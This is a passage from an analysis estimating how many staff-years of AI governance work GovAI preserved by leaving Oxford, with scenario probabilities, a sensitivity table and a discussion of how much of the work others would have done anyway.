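| Alternative | Assumed chance | Staff-years at GovAI, 2022–2025 | Staff-years saved by leaving | Saved if others do half of the missing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks and closes | 24% | 19 | 72 | 36 |
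| Moves within Oxford | 40% | 44 | 47 | 23 |
| Disperses and restarts | 16% | 36 | 55 | 27 |
| The Faculty relents | 20% | 57 | 34 | 17 |
| Weighted average | | 39 | 52 | 26 |

On these assumptions, leaving preserved a lot of GovAI's work, even if the group would probably have survived in some form at Oxford. Had it stayed, it would have spent at least a year shrinking while the real GovAI was hiring. The Oxford estimate may overstate how large GovAI would have been, because it puts the group at 18 or 19 staff by the end of 2025, nearly twice as many as the Initiative lists.

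The last column allows for dispersal. If GovAI had stayed small, some of the people it hired would have worked on AI governance elsewhere, and funders would have given some of its money to other groups. That work would not have been lost, so it shouldn't count as saved. The next table shows how much the weighted average moves when one assumption changes and the others stay fixed.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Average staff-years saved |
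|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lost each year under the freeze | 25% | 18% to 38% | 49 to 56 |
| Chance that FHI closes anyway | 80% | 60% to 95% | 47 to 55 |
| Chance of no other home after a closure | 50% | 20% to 80% | 47 to 56 |
| People added each year in Oxford after the freeze | 5 | 10 down to 2 | 42 to 58 |
| Share of the missing work that others would do | None | 80% down to none | 10 to 52 |

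The answer depends far more on how much of the work others would have done than on anything else. Different views on whether AI governance researchers would have found similar work elsewhere could change it fivefold. Disagreements about whether the Faculty would have closed FHI, or whether GovAI could have joined another part of Oxford, change it by only about ten staff-years.

The people GovAI hired had good alternatives, as shown by those who left for RAND, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But GovAI also trained newcomers like Heim, who might never have entered the field otherwise. Governments and companies were struggling to find such experts in 2023, so they could not easily have replaced the ones GovAI trained. The share of GovAI's people who would have done this work anyway was probably lower in 2022, when few other organisations did it, than in 2025, when many did.

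A funder could estimate the share by asking people who turned down a GovAI job, or narrowly missed one, what they did instead. If most of them were working on AI governance a year later, GovAI's extra posts added less than its headcount suggests. The estimate would also help with future spin-outs, since it depends more on a field's job market than on one host's faults.

Staff-years are a crude measure. They count a new assistant the same as an experienced director, ignore the fellows, and stop at the end of 2025, when GovAI was still growing. They also leave out the staff time spent on moving. If the exits from Oxford and EV took four staff-years in all, which is a guess, leaving was still worthwhile unless others would have done more than about 92% of the missing work.
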